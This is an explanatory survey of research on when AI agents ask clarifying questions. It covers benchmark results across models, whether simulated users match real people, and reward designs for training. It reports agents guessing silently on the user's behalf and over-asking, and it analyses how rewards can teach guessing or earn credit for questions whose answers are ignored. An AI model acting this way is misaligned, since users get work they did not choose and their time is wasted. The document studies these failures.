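In February 2026, Pu and colleagues ran five models on 285 underspecified versions of tasks from three benchmarks. The table shows the share of runs in which each agent asked at least one question, followed by the gain in pass@3 (in points) from having a question tool.

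| Model | MCP-Atlas (tool use) | TheAgentCompany (office work) | SWE-Bench Pro (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32.0 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32.0 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%, +31.0 | 48%, +7.1 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26.0 | 18%, +4.8 | 12%, +4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21.0 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1.0 |

On MCP-Atlas, the models averaged a pass@3 of 96% on the complete tasks, 44% on the underspecified ones, and 73% when they could ask, so asking recovered a little over half of the loss. On SWE-Bench Pro, only GPT-5.2 gained much from asking. The others went ahead with the repair and often succeeded, because most of the altered software tasks could be solved without the missing information.

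Sonnet's ask rate was 79% on office work and 11% on software, so a single benchmark reveals little about how often a model asks in general. As in the tests by Trinh and colleagues, models seem to treat programming as work they can do without help.

A language model then reviewed the runs that contained questions. It judged that GPT-5.2 over-asked in 38% of its reviewed runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 22%, and Gemini 3 Flash in 8%. It also judged that Gemini 3 Flash under-asked in 31% of its reviewed runs and GPT-5.2 in 21%. The true difference in under-asking is probably larger, because the review excluded runs in which the agent asked nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash had many more of those.

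Telling an agent to plan first can make it ask more questions without improving its judgement about when to ask. On the office tasks that GPT-5.2 could not do without the missing facts, it asked in 74% of runs with the simplest prompt and 77% with a planning prompt. On tasks where it could infer the facts, planning raised the rate from 58% to 88%. Nearly all the extra questions on these tasks were unnecessary, though there were only 15 such tasks.

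An agent may do worse when a user describes a detail vaguely than when the user leaves it out. With no way to ask, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 29.6% when researchers deleted a detail from office tasks, and 19.2% when they replaced it with something vague, such as "the file". The researchers suggest that a vague phrase encourages an agent to make a confident assumption, while a missing detail may be easier to notice.

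Agents also adjusted to what they knew about the user. In the experiment with the busy executive described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the user was waiting, 241 when the user was working on something else but available, and 124 when the user was the executive. It also took some account of how much it needed the answer, averaging 0.99 questions per run when the missing facts were essential and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when it could infer the facts and the user was busy.

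This is limited evidence about the agent's own judgement, because Claude may have been following instructions instead of weighing the user's time. The note about the waiting user also included an instruction not to guess. The note about the busy user included instructions to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details.

### Why GPT models asked most in one test and least in another

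GPT-5.2 asked more than any other model in the February study, while GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 asked least in the April test. Yet GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 asked similar numbers of questions. On MCP-Atlas in February, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and averaged 1.73 questions in those runs, or about 1.7 across all runs. GPT-5.4 asked 1.7 or 1.8 per task in April.

Pu and colleagues removed one or two pieces of information from each task, while Trinh and colleagues introduced an average of 3.8 gaps per task. An agent that asks a couple of questions and then starts work therefore looks eager to ask in the first test and reluctant in the second. The measures widen the difference, because one question is enough to count toward the ask rate but not to achieve full recall.

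GPT-5.2 also tended to ask several questions in one message, which could get several answers from February's simulated user but only one from April's.

Claude's rate of asking changed more between the two tests than GPT's did. Opus 4.5 asked about 0.8 questions per run on MCP-Atlas, while Opus 4.6 asked more than four per task in the April test. The most likely explanation is that many of the gaps in the April tasks became apparent only during the work. Trinh and colleagues found that in SWE-agent, GPT models asked early while Claude models explored first. Asking early works when the instructions are visibly incomplete, but an agent has to explore to find out that seven columns in a database could all be the "overall" rating.

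The prompts also differed. Pu and colleagues warned agents that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Trinh and colleagues told agents to ask about anything they could not resolve, which helps only if the agent notices the problem. Stronger instructions had a large effect in Codex, which suggests that such differences matter. However, nobody has run the same GPT version on both benchmarks with both prompts, so each factor's contribution is unknown. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 shows that the version alone can change the result a lot.

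### Clarification, impossible goals and approval

The 516 errands that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026 test whether agents ask for missing details, report impossible goals, and get approval before acting. Of these tasks, 306 require one of the three behaviors, and the other 210 combine two or three. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 operating the apps by writing code, succeeded on 48.6% of tasks. The same model succeeded on only 27.3% when it called the apps' functions directly.

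The table gives the success rates of three of the agents that wrote code, counting only tasks on which they asked every required question.

| What the agent had to do | Claude Opus 4.7 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an impossible goal | 61.8% | 51.0% | 34.3% |
| Get approval | 60.8% | 66.7% | 48.0% |
| Clarify an underspecified goal | 50.0% | 36.3% | 25.5% |
| Two or three of these | 35.7% | 20.9% | 17.6% |

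Clarification was the hardest of the three situations for each agent, probably because the other two are easier to notice. An email to an address that doesn't exist produces an error, and a user who wants to approve a price increase may have said so in the instructions. But no error appears when an agent picks one of two shirts. An agent that handles errors and approvals well may still be poor at noticing that it has made a choice on the user's behalf.

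The combined tasks seem to be hard mainly because the agent has to get more than one thing right. Claude averaged about 57.5% on the three separate kinds. If success on each kind were independent, it would get two right about 33% of the time (0.575²), which is close to its result on the combinations. Claude was also inconsistent. The clarification tasks come in sets of three versions of the same scenario, and although it succeeded on half of the tasks, it succeeded on all three versions in only 23.5% of the sets.

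Much of the difficulty disappears when agents have the facts. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% of the tasks in the normal setting, where it had to ask for them, and on 78.1% when it had full information. The full-information figure doesn't depend on asking the right questions, but this should make little difference, because agents that completed a task in the normal setting had asked all the required questions. On tasks they failed, they had asked between 37% and 40% of the required questions.

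### Noticing a gap, asking about it and using the answer

An agent can fail to notice that a task is missing information, ask a poor question about it, or misuse the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested these steps separately, using software issues in their original form and in a shortened version without key details. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are of historical interest, but separating the steps helps explain later results.

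The researchers tested whether agents notice missing information by giving them a mix of complete and shortened issues, with three levels of encouragement to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate. With a neutral prompt, it failed to ask on 44% of the shortened issues and asked needlessly on 8% of the complete ones. When it was told that asking questions was critical to success, these figures fell to 18% and 3%.

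Encouragement to ask did not help every model distinguish underspecified issues from complete ones. With the strongest prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on nearly every issue, including 93% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked with any prompt, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the encouragement grew stronger. The researchers looked for questions only in the first three turns, so this part of the study provides little evidence about gaps that appear later.

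When required to ask, Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per issue on average and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, but they obtained about the same amount of information. Claude inspected the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. DeepSeek often asked for implementation details that a typical user would not know.

The paper also argues that models differ in how well they use answers, since Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 learned the same amount, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. But Haiku is a weaker programmer, and each model's score was a similar fraction of what it could achieve with full information. Qwen 3 Coder provides better evidence, because it sometimes searched the code for the faulty file after the user had told it where the file was. In the study by Chen and colleagues, some agents forgot earlier requirements after getting a reply,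 or asked several questions at once and mixed up the answers.

For agents that search the web, noticing ambiguity seems to be the main difficulty. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) tested 11 models on 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguities in total. Each question took several steps to answer, and at an ambiguous step a search would return several candidates or none. The agent could then ask a simulated user for a clue.

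With a neutral prompt, the agent that asked most averaged 0.84 questions per task, even though tasks had 2.2 ambiguities on average. GPT-5.4 asked 0.51 and Claude Opus 4.7 asked 0.58, so GPT-5.4 was not unusually reluctant to ask here. For most models, about 90% of the questions were accurate, and the answers usually let the agent complete the step.

Adding a warning about possible ambiguity to the prompt raised the average F1 score for detecting ambiguity from 45% to 65%, but the average share of correct final answers rose only from 29% to 34%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 41% to 53%, while Claude's did not improve even though it asked almost twice as often.

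Tao and colleagues found that the most common failure was to keep searching, and that agents that did so often did worse than agents that guessed. More searching can't reveal which of several matching films the user had in mind. The search rule Wang and colleagues derived would stop such an agent after a few failures, but only if inconclusive results counted as failures.

### Results from November 2026

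Frequent questions are of limited use if the agent can't tell which facts matter. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses to shifts. Optimization software identified which missing facts would change the best plan. The tasks also included similarly worded facts that would not change it and so had no value of information.

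Four frontier models uncovered between 39% and 52% of the facts that changed the plan, and between 32% and 41% of those that did not. Their first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. The irrelevant questions are partly understandable, because working out whether one nurse's day off affects the schedule may take a lot of calculation. Missing 48% to 61% of the important facts is a more serious failure, and it suggests that high scores on software and database tasks don't yet extend to planning.

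Agents can also succeed without asking, which makes the problem easy to overlook. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites while receiving first-person images, and includes 28 tasks with ambiguous requests. Four models made 112 attempts at these tasks and finished with the right item in 78. The researchers reviewed each success for what the agent knew when it chose. In three, the user had answered a question first. In 69, at least two items still fitted the request, and the agent picked one without finding out which the user meant.

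## Do results with simulated users hold for real people?

In most of the tests described so far, a language model answered the agent's questions. This simulated user determines which questions count as answerable, how much each reply reveals, and whether the reply is right. Suppose the agent returning the shirt asks, "Can you tell me more about the return?" One simulated user might reject the question as too vague. Another might name the white shirt, and a third might name the shirt, the refund method and the reason for the return. The agent's score would differ depending on which simulated user it had, even though it asked the same question.

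### Fixed replies and free conversation

The simulated user that Trinh and colleagues built can reply only with a recorded answer or the words "irrelevant question". It runs on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that never changes, so other researchers can repeat the test later under the same conditions. *ClarEval* (2026) uses a lookup table, so an agent that asks what order a list should be in always gets the reply "Sort it descending."

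Fixed replies are sometimes harsher than a person would be. Trinh and colleagues reject questions that address the right topic but don't isolate the missing fact, whereas a helpful coworker might well mention the fact anyway. Fixed replies can also give the agent a hint, because "Irrelevant question" usually means that the agent can settle the point however it likes. A person often just answers a needless question, so the agent never learns that it was needless.

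τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, is at the other extreme. A language model plays the customer, writing its own messages based on a goal and some personal details. This allows a more natural conversation, but the simulated customer may behave differently on each run, and it may cause a failure instead of the agent.

Chen and colleagues chose a middle way, with a simulated user that words its replies naturally but works from a fixed set of facts. GPT-5.5's success rate ranged from 39.2% to 44.5%, depending on which of three models played the user. They also reviewed 312 replies and found four incorrect. The reviewers judged whether a person with the same knowledge would reply similarly, so their check doesn't establish whether real users would have that knowledge.

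### Comparisons with people

Two studies replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model playing the customer. On 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom played the customer in four tasks from a set of 18. The set had three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. The average with US participants was close, at 45.2%, but the results at individual levels differed by 15.1 points on average. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had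 always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

Part of the difference on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. Chance explains the drop at the 60% level less well, although that drop is based on only three tasks.

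The simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the difference was nearly 19 points. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers. People introduced more ambiguity and misunderstanding, which a good clarifying question might have caught. Tests with simulated customers therefore give agents fewer chances to show that they can ask such questions.

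The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating users, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people, which the researchers attribute to those models' difficulty following complex instructions.

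The simulated users tended to give more information at once than people did. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later was not sure which order it was. GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences and said without being asked that it didn't remember the order number. The person's conversation took eight turns and GPT-4o's took three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

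Prompting did not easily fix this. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. Its politeness moved closer to the human level, but the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Some of the gap between simulated and human results is ordinary variation among people. On a measure like the one that gave 15.1 points in the first study, separate groups of participants differed from each other by 8.1 points, and GPT-4o differed from people by 9.6.

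In both studies, participants played a role and had most of the relevant facts in front of them. They were also there to finish the task, which gave them good reason to reply promptly. Real customers may differ from simulated ones more than these participants did. Both studies also used customer-service tasks that weren't designed to test clarification questions, so their results can't be used to directly correct the scores in the previous section.

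### Faults that success rates miss

A simulated user may not follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) had seven models play the user in 375 customer-service tasks, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model played the user. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user broke at least one of its instructions.

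The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. One opened with its name and phone number, although its instructions were to wait. On average, success was only about four points lower when this happened, and in many comparisons it was higher. But in successful conversations with such users, the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls. The fault therefore has little effect on the success rate but changes the behaviour that a test of asking should measure, and an agent may appear reluctant to ask when the user has already given it the answer.

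Jain and Sandhu measured how well simulated users followed instructions, not how closely they resembled real people. Their checks also missed some faults. A separate mechanical check found 54 telephone-support conversations in which the simulated user had failed to take a required action, and in 23 of them it had passed every one of the paper's criteria.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested methods for checking simulated users. They planted ten faults in simulated users based on real work sessions and looked at whether the scores fell. The existing checks from SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together detected six, five and six of the faults, respectively. None detected a user that favoured one agent. The combined scores rose when the researchers told simulated users to approve broken work.

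The checks from SimulatorArena and VISTA also failed to detect simulated users whose requirements the researchers had removed. In tests of asking, such a user cannot supply the missing requirement when the agent asks for it, and the agent may be blamed for the resulting failure.

Unaltered simulated users also made mistakes. In one session, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced both images, while another only wrote prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In another session, the real user had only described what was going wrong with a program, but the simulated user found the faulty code and proposed the fix. An agent that asks such a simulated user a technical question will get a better answer than the real person could have given.

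The checks detected all ten faults. However, the researchers designed both the faults and the checks, and a fault counted as detected if any one score fell reliably. Identifying individual faulty conversations was much harder. For faults in a user's goal, requirements or manner, a threshold that let through 5% of faulty conversations kept only 10% of the normal simulated ones.

### Wrong, missing and late answers

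Most tests of asking assume that the user knows the answer and gives it immediately. Trinh and colleagues accept a gap only if it has a single, unambiguous answer. If people answered each question correctly 95% of the time, an agent that asked perfect questions about all four gaps in a task and trusted the replies would have all four facts right only 81% of the time.

Real users may also lack the information an agent asks for. In *ABISS* (2026), a test of database agents, the simulated user can answer technical questions using fragments of the correct database query. A real person who needs an agent to write the query may not know what it should contain.

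Making a simulated user hold a mistaken belief can be difficult. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) takes real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compares the user's next message with one from GPT-6 Luna playing that user. The table shows how often each disputed what the assistant had said.

| What the assistant did | Was the assistant right? | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
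|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's belief | Yes | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user's belief | No | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's belief | Yes | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's belief | No | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users responded mainly to whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. Luna often objected when the assistant endorsed the belief Luna was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with part of a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna explained why it was wrong.

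This is not true of every simulated user, since another GPT model and two Claude models reacted to disagreement more like real users. Also, a language model judged who was right, and the conversations were not about answering an agent's questions. Still, a researcher who wants a simulated user to give wrong answers should check that it does.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated software developers on 20,859 real sessions with a coding assistant. These simulated users can be vague about a fault or blame the wrong part of the program. One might blame the template and say the time zone is fine, when the time zone is the problem. The researchers fix in advance which facts a user can reveal and how clear or mistaken the user is at each turn, but the model that plays the user chooses the wording. Every agent therefore meets much the same user, though the replies are not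 identical.

Simulated users built from recorded sessions do not necessarily match real users closely either. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) built such simulators and scored their replies for similarity to what the real user wrote next. The best simulator scored 53.2 out of 100 for single replies and 44.9 for three in a row.

Some tests include unhelpful users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a simulated user dismiss a fifth of clarification attempts with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." In the tests where the agent decided when to stop, their method, REVOIR, still gave the most accurate answers with both models. But dismissals are easy to recognise, whereas an agent can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one unless something else contradicts it.

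*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) simulates users who wander off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages, but still pursue their assigned goal. Real people also change their minds. Chen and colleagues let a simulated user revise an impossible request, but they write the revision in advance. This differs from a customer who confirms the return of the white shirt and then decides to keep it, because the agent may already have filed the return.

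Most of these tests also leave out the time spent waiting for a user to reply. In the April test, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per database task and received each answer immediately. If the agent asked its questions one at a time and a real user took 20 minutes to notice each one, the task would take an extra hour and a half.

### Which results are likely to hold

Simulated users allow experiments that would be impractical with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues needed 451 people for 495 conversations. At the prices Jain and Sandhu report, one of the more obedient models could play the user in 64,000 conversations for about $1,100. A developer can also change one instruction to the agent and repeat the whole test the same day.

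Some findings barely depend on how the simulated user behaves. Comparisons between agents with full information and agents that cannot ask involve no replies. In tests where the user speaks only when asked, the replies cannot affect whether the agent asks a first question. For example, when Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing in Pu and colleagues' software tasks, a better simulated user would have made no difference.

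Large differences between agents are also likely to hold for real people. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents by simulated users' reactions and compared the ranking with one based on real users' reactions. The best simulated user on this measure had a rank correlation of 0.67, meaning it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did. Another simulated user resembled real users more closely overall but had a correlation of 0.44, or about 26 pairs.

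Small differences between models are less reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 6.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 in Chen and colleagues' test, but using a different model to play the user changed GPT-5.5's score by up to 5.3 points. Rankings can also depend on how many turns the user takes. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.1 had fixed the most faults after one turn, but GPT-6 Astra had fixed the most by the eighth.

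Exact success rates, the number of questions agents ask and the share that are relevant depend most on the simulated user. The newest agents' scores of nearly 80% on Trinh and colleagues' leaderboard therefore show that they have become much better at getting recorded facts from a source that is always right. It is still unknown how often they would succeed with a person who is unsure, mistaken or busy.

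Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. When the test is about how agents ask questions, some of those people should bring their own work, because participants given an instruction sheet can look up any answer the researchers thought to include.

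## Can agents be trained to ask better?

Researchers have trained small models to ask better questions, and in one experiment the improvement carried over to conversations with real people. The difficulty is deciding what to reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the work is correct, the model may learn to guess.

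### Why rewarding success alone teaches guessing

Suppose an agent in training has to return one of two shirts, and gets a reward of 1 for returning the right one and 0 for anything else. If it guesses at random, its average reward is 0.5. If it asks, it gets 1 when a simulated user replies, but when nobody is there to reply, the question ends the run and it gets 0. When the agent can't tell which training tasks have a user, asking gives a higher average reward only if a reply is more likely than a correct guess. For an agent that is 80% sure which shirt to return, the chance of a reply would have to be above 80%.

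Standard agent benchmarks supply complete instructions, as Trinh and colleagues point out, so an agent that trains on similar tasks has no need to ask questions.

If training rewards only success, an agent also gets the same reward for returning wrong work as for stopping with an unanswered question, though the user would much rather have the question. Adding a penalty for wrong work corrects this.

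| What the agent does | Average reward for success alone | With a penalty of 4 for a wrong return |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses when 50% sure | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Guesses when 90% sure | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Asks, and the user replies | 1 | 1 |
| Asks, and the run ends | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, an agent that can't get a reply does better to guess only if it is more than 80% sure.

Training with a simulated user who always replies would make questions worthwhile, but it wouldn't discourage needless ones. An agent that solves a fully specified task would get a reward of 1 even if it asked ten questions first.

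Tasks with several gaps have a different problem, because a good question about only one gap earns almost no reward. If a task has four gaps with 50 possible answers each, an agent that asks about one and guesses the other three will succeed about once in 125,000 attempts. And if a model doesn't ask in any of its attempts, training has no successful question to reinforce.

### Rewarding each good question

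Trinh and colleagues therefore rewarded the questions themselves. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and held out 30 tasks of each kind for testing. The model had the same harness and tools as the larger models in their tests.

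Each question earned 0.3 if it hit one of the task's gaps, and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated a question about a gap the agent had already resolved. At the end of the run, the agent also earned the share of gaps it had found:

total reward = 0.3 × (questions that hit a gap) − 0.1 × (irrelevant or repeated questions) + (gaps found / all gaps)

The researchers could have used Ask-F1 as the reward, but it gives only one number at the end of the run, so it provides little guidance about individual questions. Their formula ranks the three agents from the sales report example in the same order as Ask-F1 does. The silent agent earns 0. The selective agent asks three good questions, finds three of the four gaps, and earns 0.9 + 0.75 = 1.65. The constant agent finds all four gaps but asks 16 irrelevant questions, and earns 1.2 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.6.

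Each version of the model improved in precision, recall, Ask-F1 and pass@3 on test tasks of the kind it had trained on. Each also improved on the other kind, though by less. Trinh and colleagues show these gains in a chart but don't state the figures. With 30 test tasks of each kind, a single task changes pass@3 by 3.3 points, so a small gain could easily be noise.

The researchers consider the transfer their best evidence that the model learned a general skill, detecting uncertainty it cannot resolve alone, rather than a set of rules about databases or software. The transfer does make such rules an unlikely explanation. But both kinds of task use the same question tool, the same language model to judge relevance and the same rules for constructing gaps, and every task has three to five gaps. A model could therefore improve on both by learning habits that suit the benchmark, such as asking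 roughly four narrowly worded questions before it finishes.

### What this reward could teach by mistake

Every training task had at least three gaps, so the model never practised on a complete one. The reward deducts 0.1 for asking about something the files already contain, which discourages some needless questions. Precision also rose, so the model did not simply ask more about everything. But this training teaches a model to choose among questions on an underspecified task, which is different from recognising a task that needs none. If the model had learned to always ask four questions, at five minutes each, it would take 20 minutes of the user's time even when the request for a report had no gaps.

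The researchers could easily check this by running the trained model on the complete version they already have of each task and counting its questions, but they report no such test.

The penalty for irrelevant questions is also small. On a task with four gaps, finding a new gap adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward, so the agent gains on average from any question with more than a 15% chance (0.1 / 0.65) of finding one. An agent that found all four gaps could also ask 21 irrelevant questions and still earn more than a silent agent, although its Ask-F1 would be only 28%. A developer whose users dislike interruptions would need a larger penalty.

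Trinh and colleagues set the final reward to 0 if the agent finds no gaps, to stop the model from learning never to ask. This rule changes nothing, because the share of gaps found is already 0 in that case. The incentive to ask comes from the higher reward for good questions.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task or when it asks. An agent could write the whole sales report using calendar quarters, ask which quarters the user wanted, ignore the reply, and still receive the full reward for the question. The rise in pass@3 suggests that the trained model did use the answers, but the reward didn't require it to. Adding a reward for passing the task would fix this without bringing back the incentive to guess, as long as the tasks are too hard to pass by luck.

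### Rewarding questions that users can answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI, a model based on Qwen3 8B that only asks questions. It reads a description of a software bug and asks all its questions at once. A simulated user answers them, and a separate agent then fixes the bug.

They decided against using the success of the repair as the reward. Scoring a single set of questions would have required a whole repair attempt of up to 30 steps, and the result would not have shown which question helped. Instead, they scored each set on four properties, in this order:

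1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the description doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or questions the model asked about other faults.
3. Answerability is the share whose answers appear in the complete description.
4. Relevance is the average importance of the information requested, using weights based on the Shapley values described earlier. Details of the error have a weight of 0.340, and the expected behaviour has 0.105.

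Each property contributes a quarter of the reward, but a set that fails one stage earns nothing and goes no further. The order matters because a redundant question is easy to answer. Without this order, the model could earn a good score by asking what exit code the build returns when the description already says that the build fails with exit code 1.

The model was first trained on 3,000 examples of good questions, then with the reward on 1,000 other descriptions. The test used 250 underspecified faults, and the same agent did all the repairs.

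| Source of the questions | Repairs that succeeded | Questions per fault | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI, trained on examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI, without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI, without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
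| Complete description, no questions | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI's questions recovered 75% of the success lost to missing information, compared with 69% for GPT-5's. That is a difference of only three repairs, so they did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. 26% of CLARITI's questions were about details of the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. When one description mentioned unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and version numbers. Among other things, GPT-5 asked for the intermediate typesetting code and whether the spaces in it were explicit or added by the typesetting program, which few people reporting a fault would know.

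The full training fairly clearly helps, but it is less clear why. Without the answerability reward, success fell by 12 percentage points to 24.4%, and the researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent's work. The figures don't establish this, because the agent still did no worse than when it asked nothing. The share of answerable questions also fell by only three percentage points, which seems too little to explain the drop in success. The version trained only on examples had a slightly higher share of answerable questions than the finished model, yet did no better than the version without the reward.

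The paper's stated reason for the relevance reward also doesn't match its own table. The paper says the reward corrects a mismatch, because the information most often missing from fault descriptions, the expected behaviour, is not the most useful. In the table, error details are both the most often missing and the most useful.

CLARITI asks its questions before any work begins, so it can't ask about gaps that appear later. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found it less reliable than GPT-5 when noticing a gap required a deep understanding of the code. Although CLARITI was trained only on underspecified descriptions, it stayed silent on one fault where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions. The researchers think this silence was a by-product of the penalties for poor questions, not something the model had explicitly learned.

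### Training for users who may stop answering

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, used a reward based on what the answers contributed to the result. They trained another version of Qwen3 8B to help people generate images. They started with a detailed description of an image, withheld some of the details, and had a language model turn the rest into an ordinary request. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what it asked. It then wrote a final description for the image generator, and a judge checked which of the withheld details were in it:

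recovered utility = weight of withheld details that appear in the final description / weight of all withheld details

The researchers' example is a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table probably matters more than the food. If the wood had a weight of 0.6, the food 0.3 and the color of the wall 0.1, a question about the wood would earn 0.6 and one about the wall 0.1. Some of the simulated users ran out of patience without warning, which gave the assistant a reason to ask its most valuable question first. The weights made little difference, as scores with and without them had a correlation of at least 0.985.

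An assistant that asks a good question but ignores the answer earns nothing under this reward, which avoids a weakness in Trinh and colleagues' reward. A lucky guess does earn credit, but Pranav M R and colleagues found that the improvement came from better interaction, not better guessing. They also varied the number of missing details so that the assistant wouldn't learn to ask a fixed number of questions. However, every request was missing at least one detail, so this assistant never practised on complete requests either.

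The assistant was then tested in a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. Participants wrote their own requests and decided when to stop. They matched reference images significantly better with the trained assistant than with the original model, while answering significantly fewer questions and spending less time. Training with simulated users can therefore improve results for real people.

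This is a favourable case, though, because a person trying to match a reference image can look at it when answering a question, and a bad image is easy to replace. The study did not test whether a similar reward would work for an agent that edits files or sends email, and researchers would need some way to list everything a user wants from such a task.

### Earlier training on simulated conversations

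Researchers were judging questions by what follows them before these experiments. Someone who rates one reply at a time may prefer a complete answer over a question, because the benefit of the question appears only later in the conversation. STaR-GATE, a method from 2024, therefore had a model hold simulated conversations and trained it on those that made a good final response more likely, where the good response came from a model that knew the user's preferences.

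Pranav M R and colleagues also describe a method by Zhang and Choi that simulates several users who mean different things by the same ambiguous question. It favours the clarification question whose answers best help each user get the right result. CollabLLM (2025) simulated future turns and combined rewards for completing the task, using the user's time efficiently and keeping the user engaged. It was tested with real people on writing tasks. Rewarding engagement might encourage longer conversations, so the efficiency reward has to offset that effect.

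These methods mostly concern conversational assistants. An agent changes files and accounts between its questions, so a simulation of what follows a question would also have to include the effects of those changes.

### What developers say they train for

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes training Claude in deliberately ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause rather than assume. Claude's constitution, which shapes its training, likewise favours raising concerns, seeking clarification or declining to proceed. Anthropic also warns that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. It wants Claude to distinguish gaps it can fill through research from questions of preference that only the user can answer.

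Anthropic doesn't describe the reward or how much of the training uses complete tasks. It reports, as a sign of the training's effect, that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. But this comparison doesn't include Claude without the training, so it can't show how much the training contributed. Anthropic cautioned in its earlier study that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as plan mode may affect the results.

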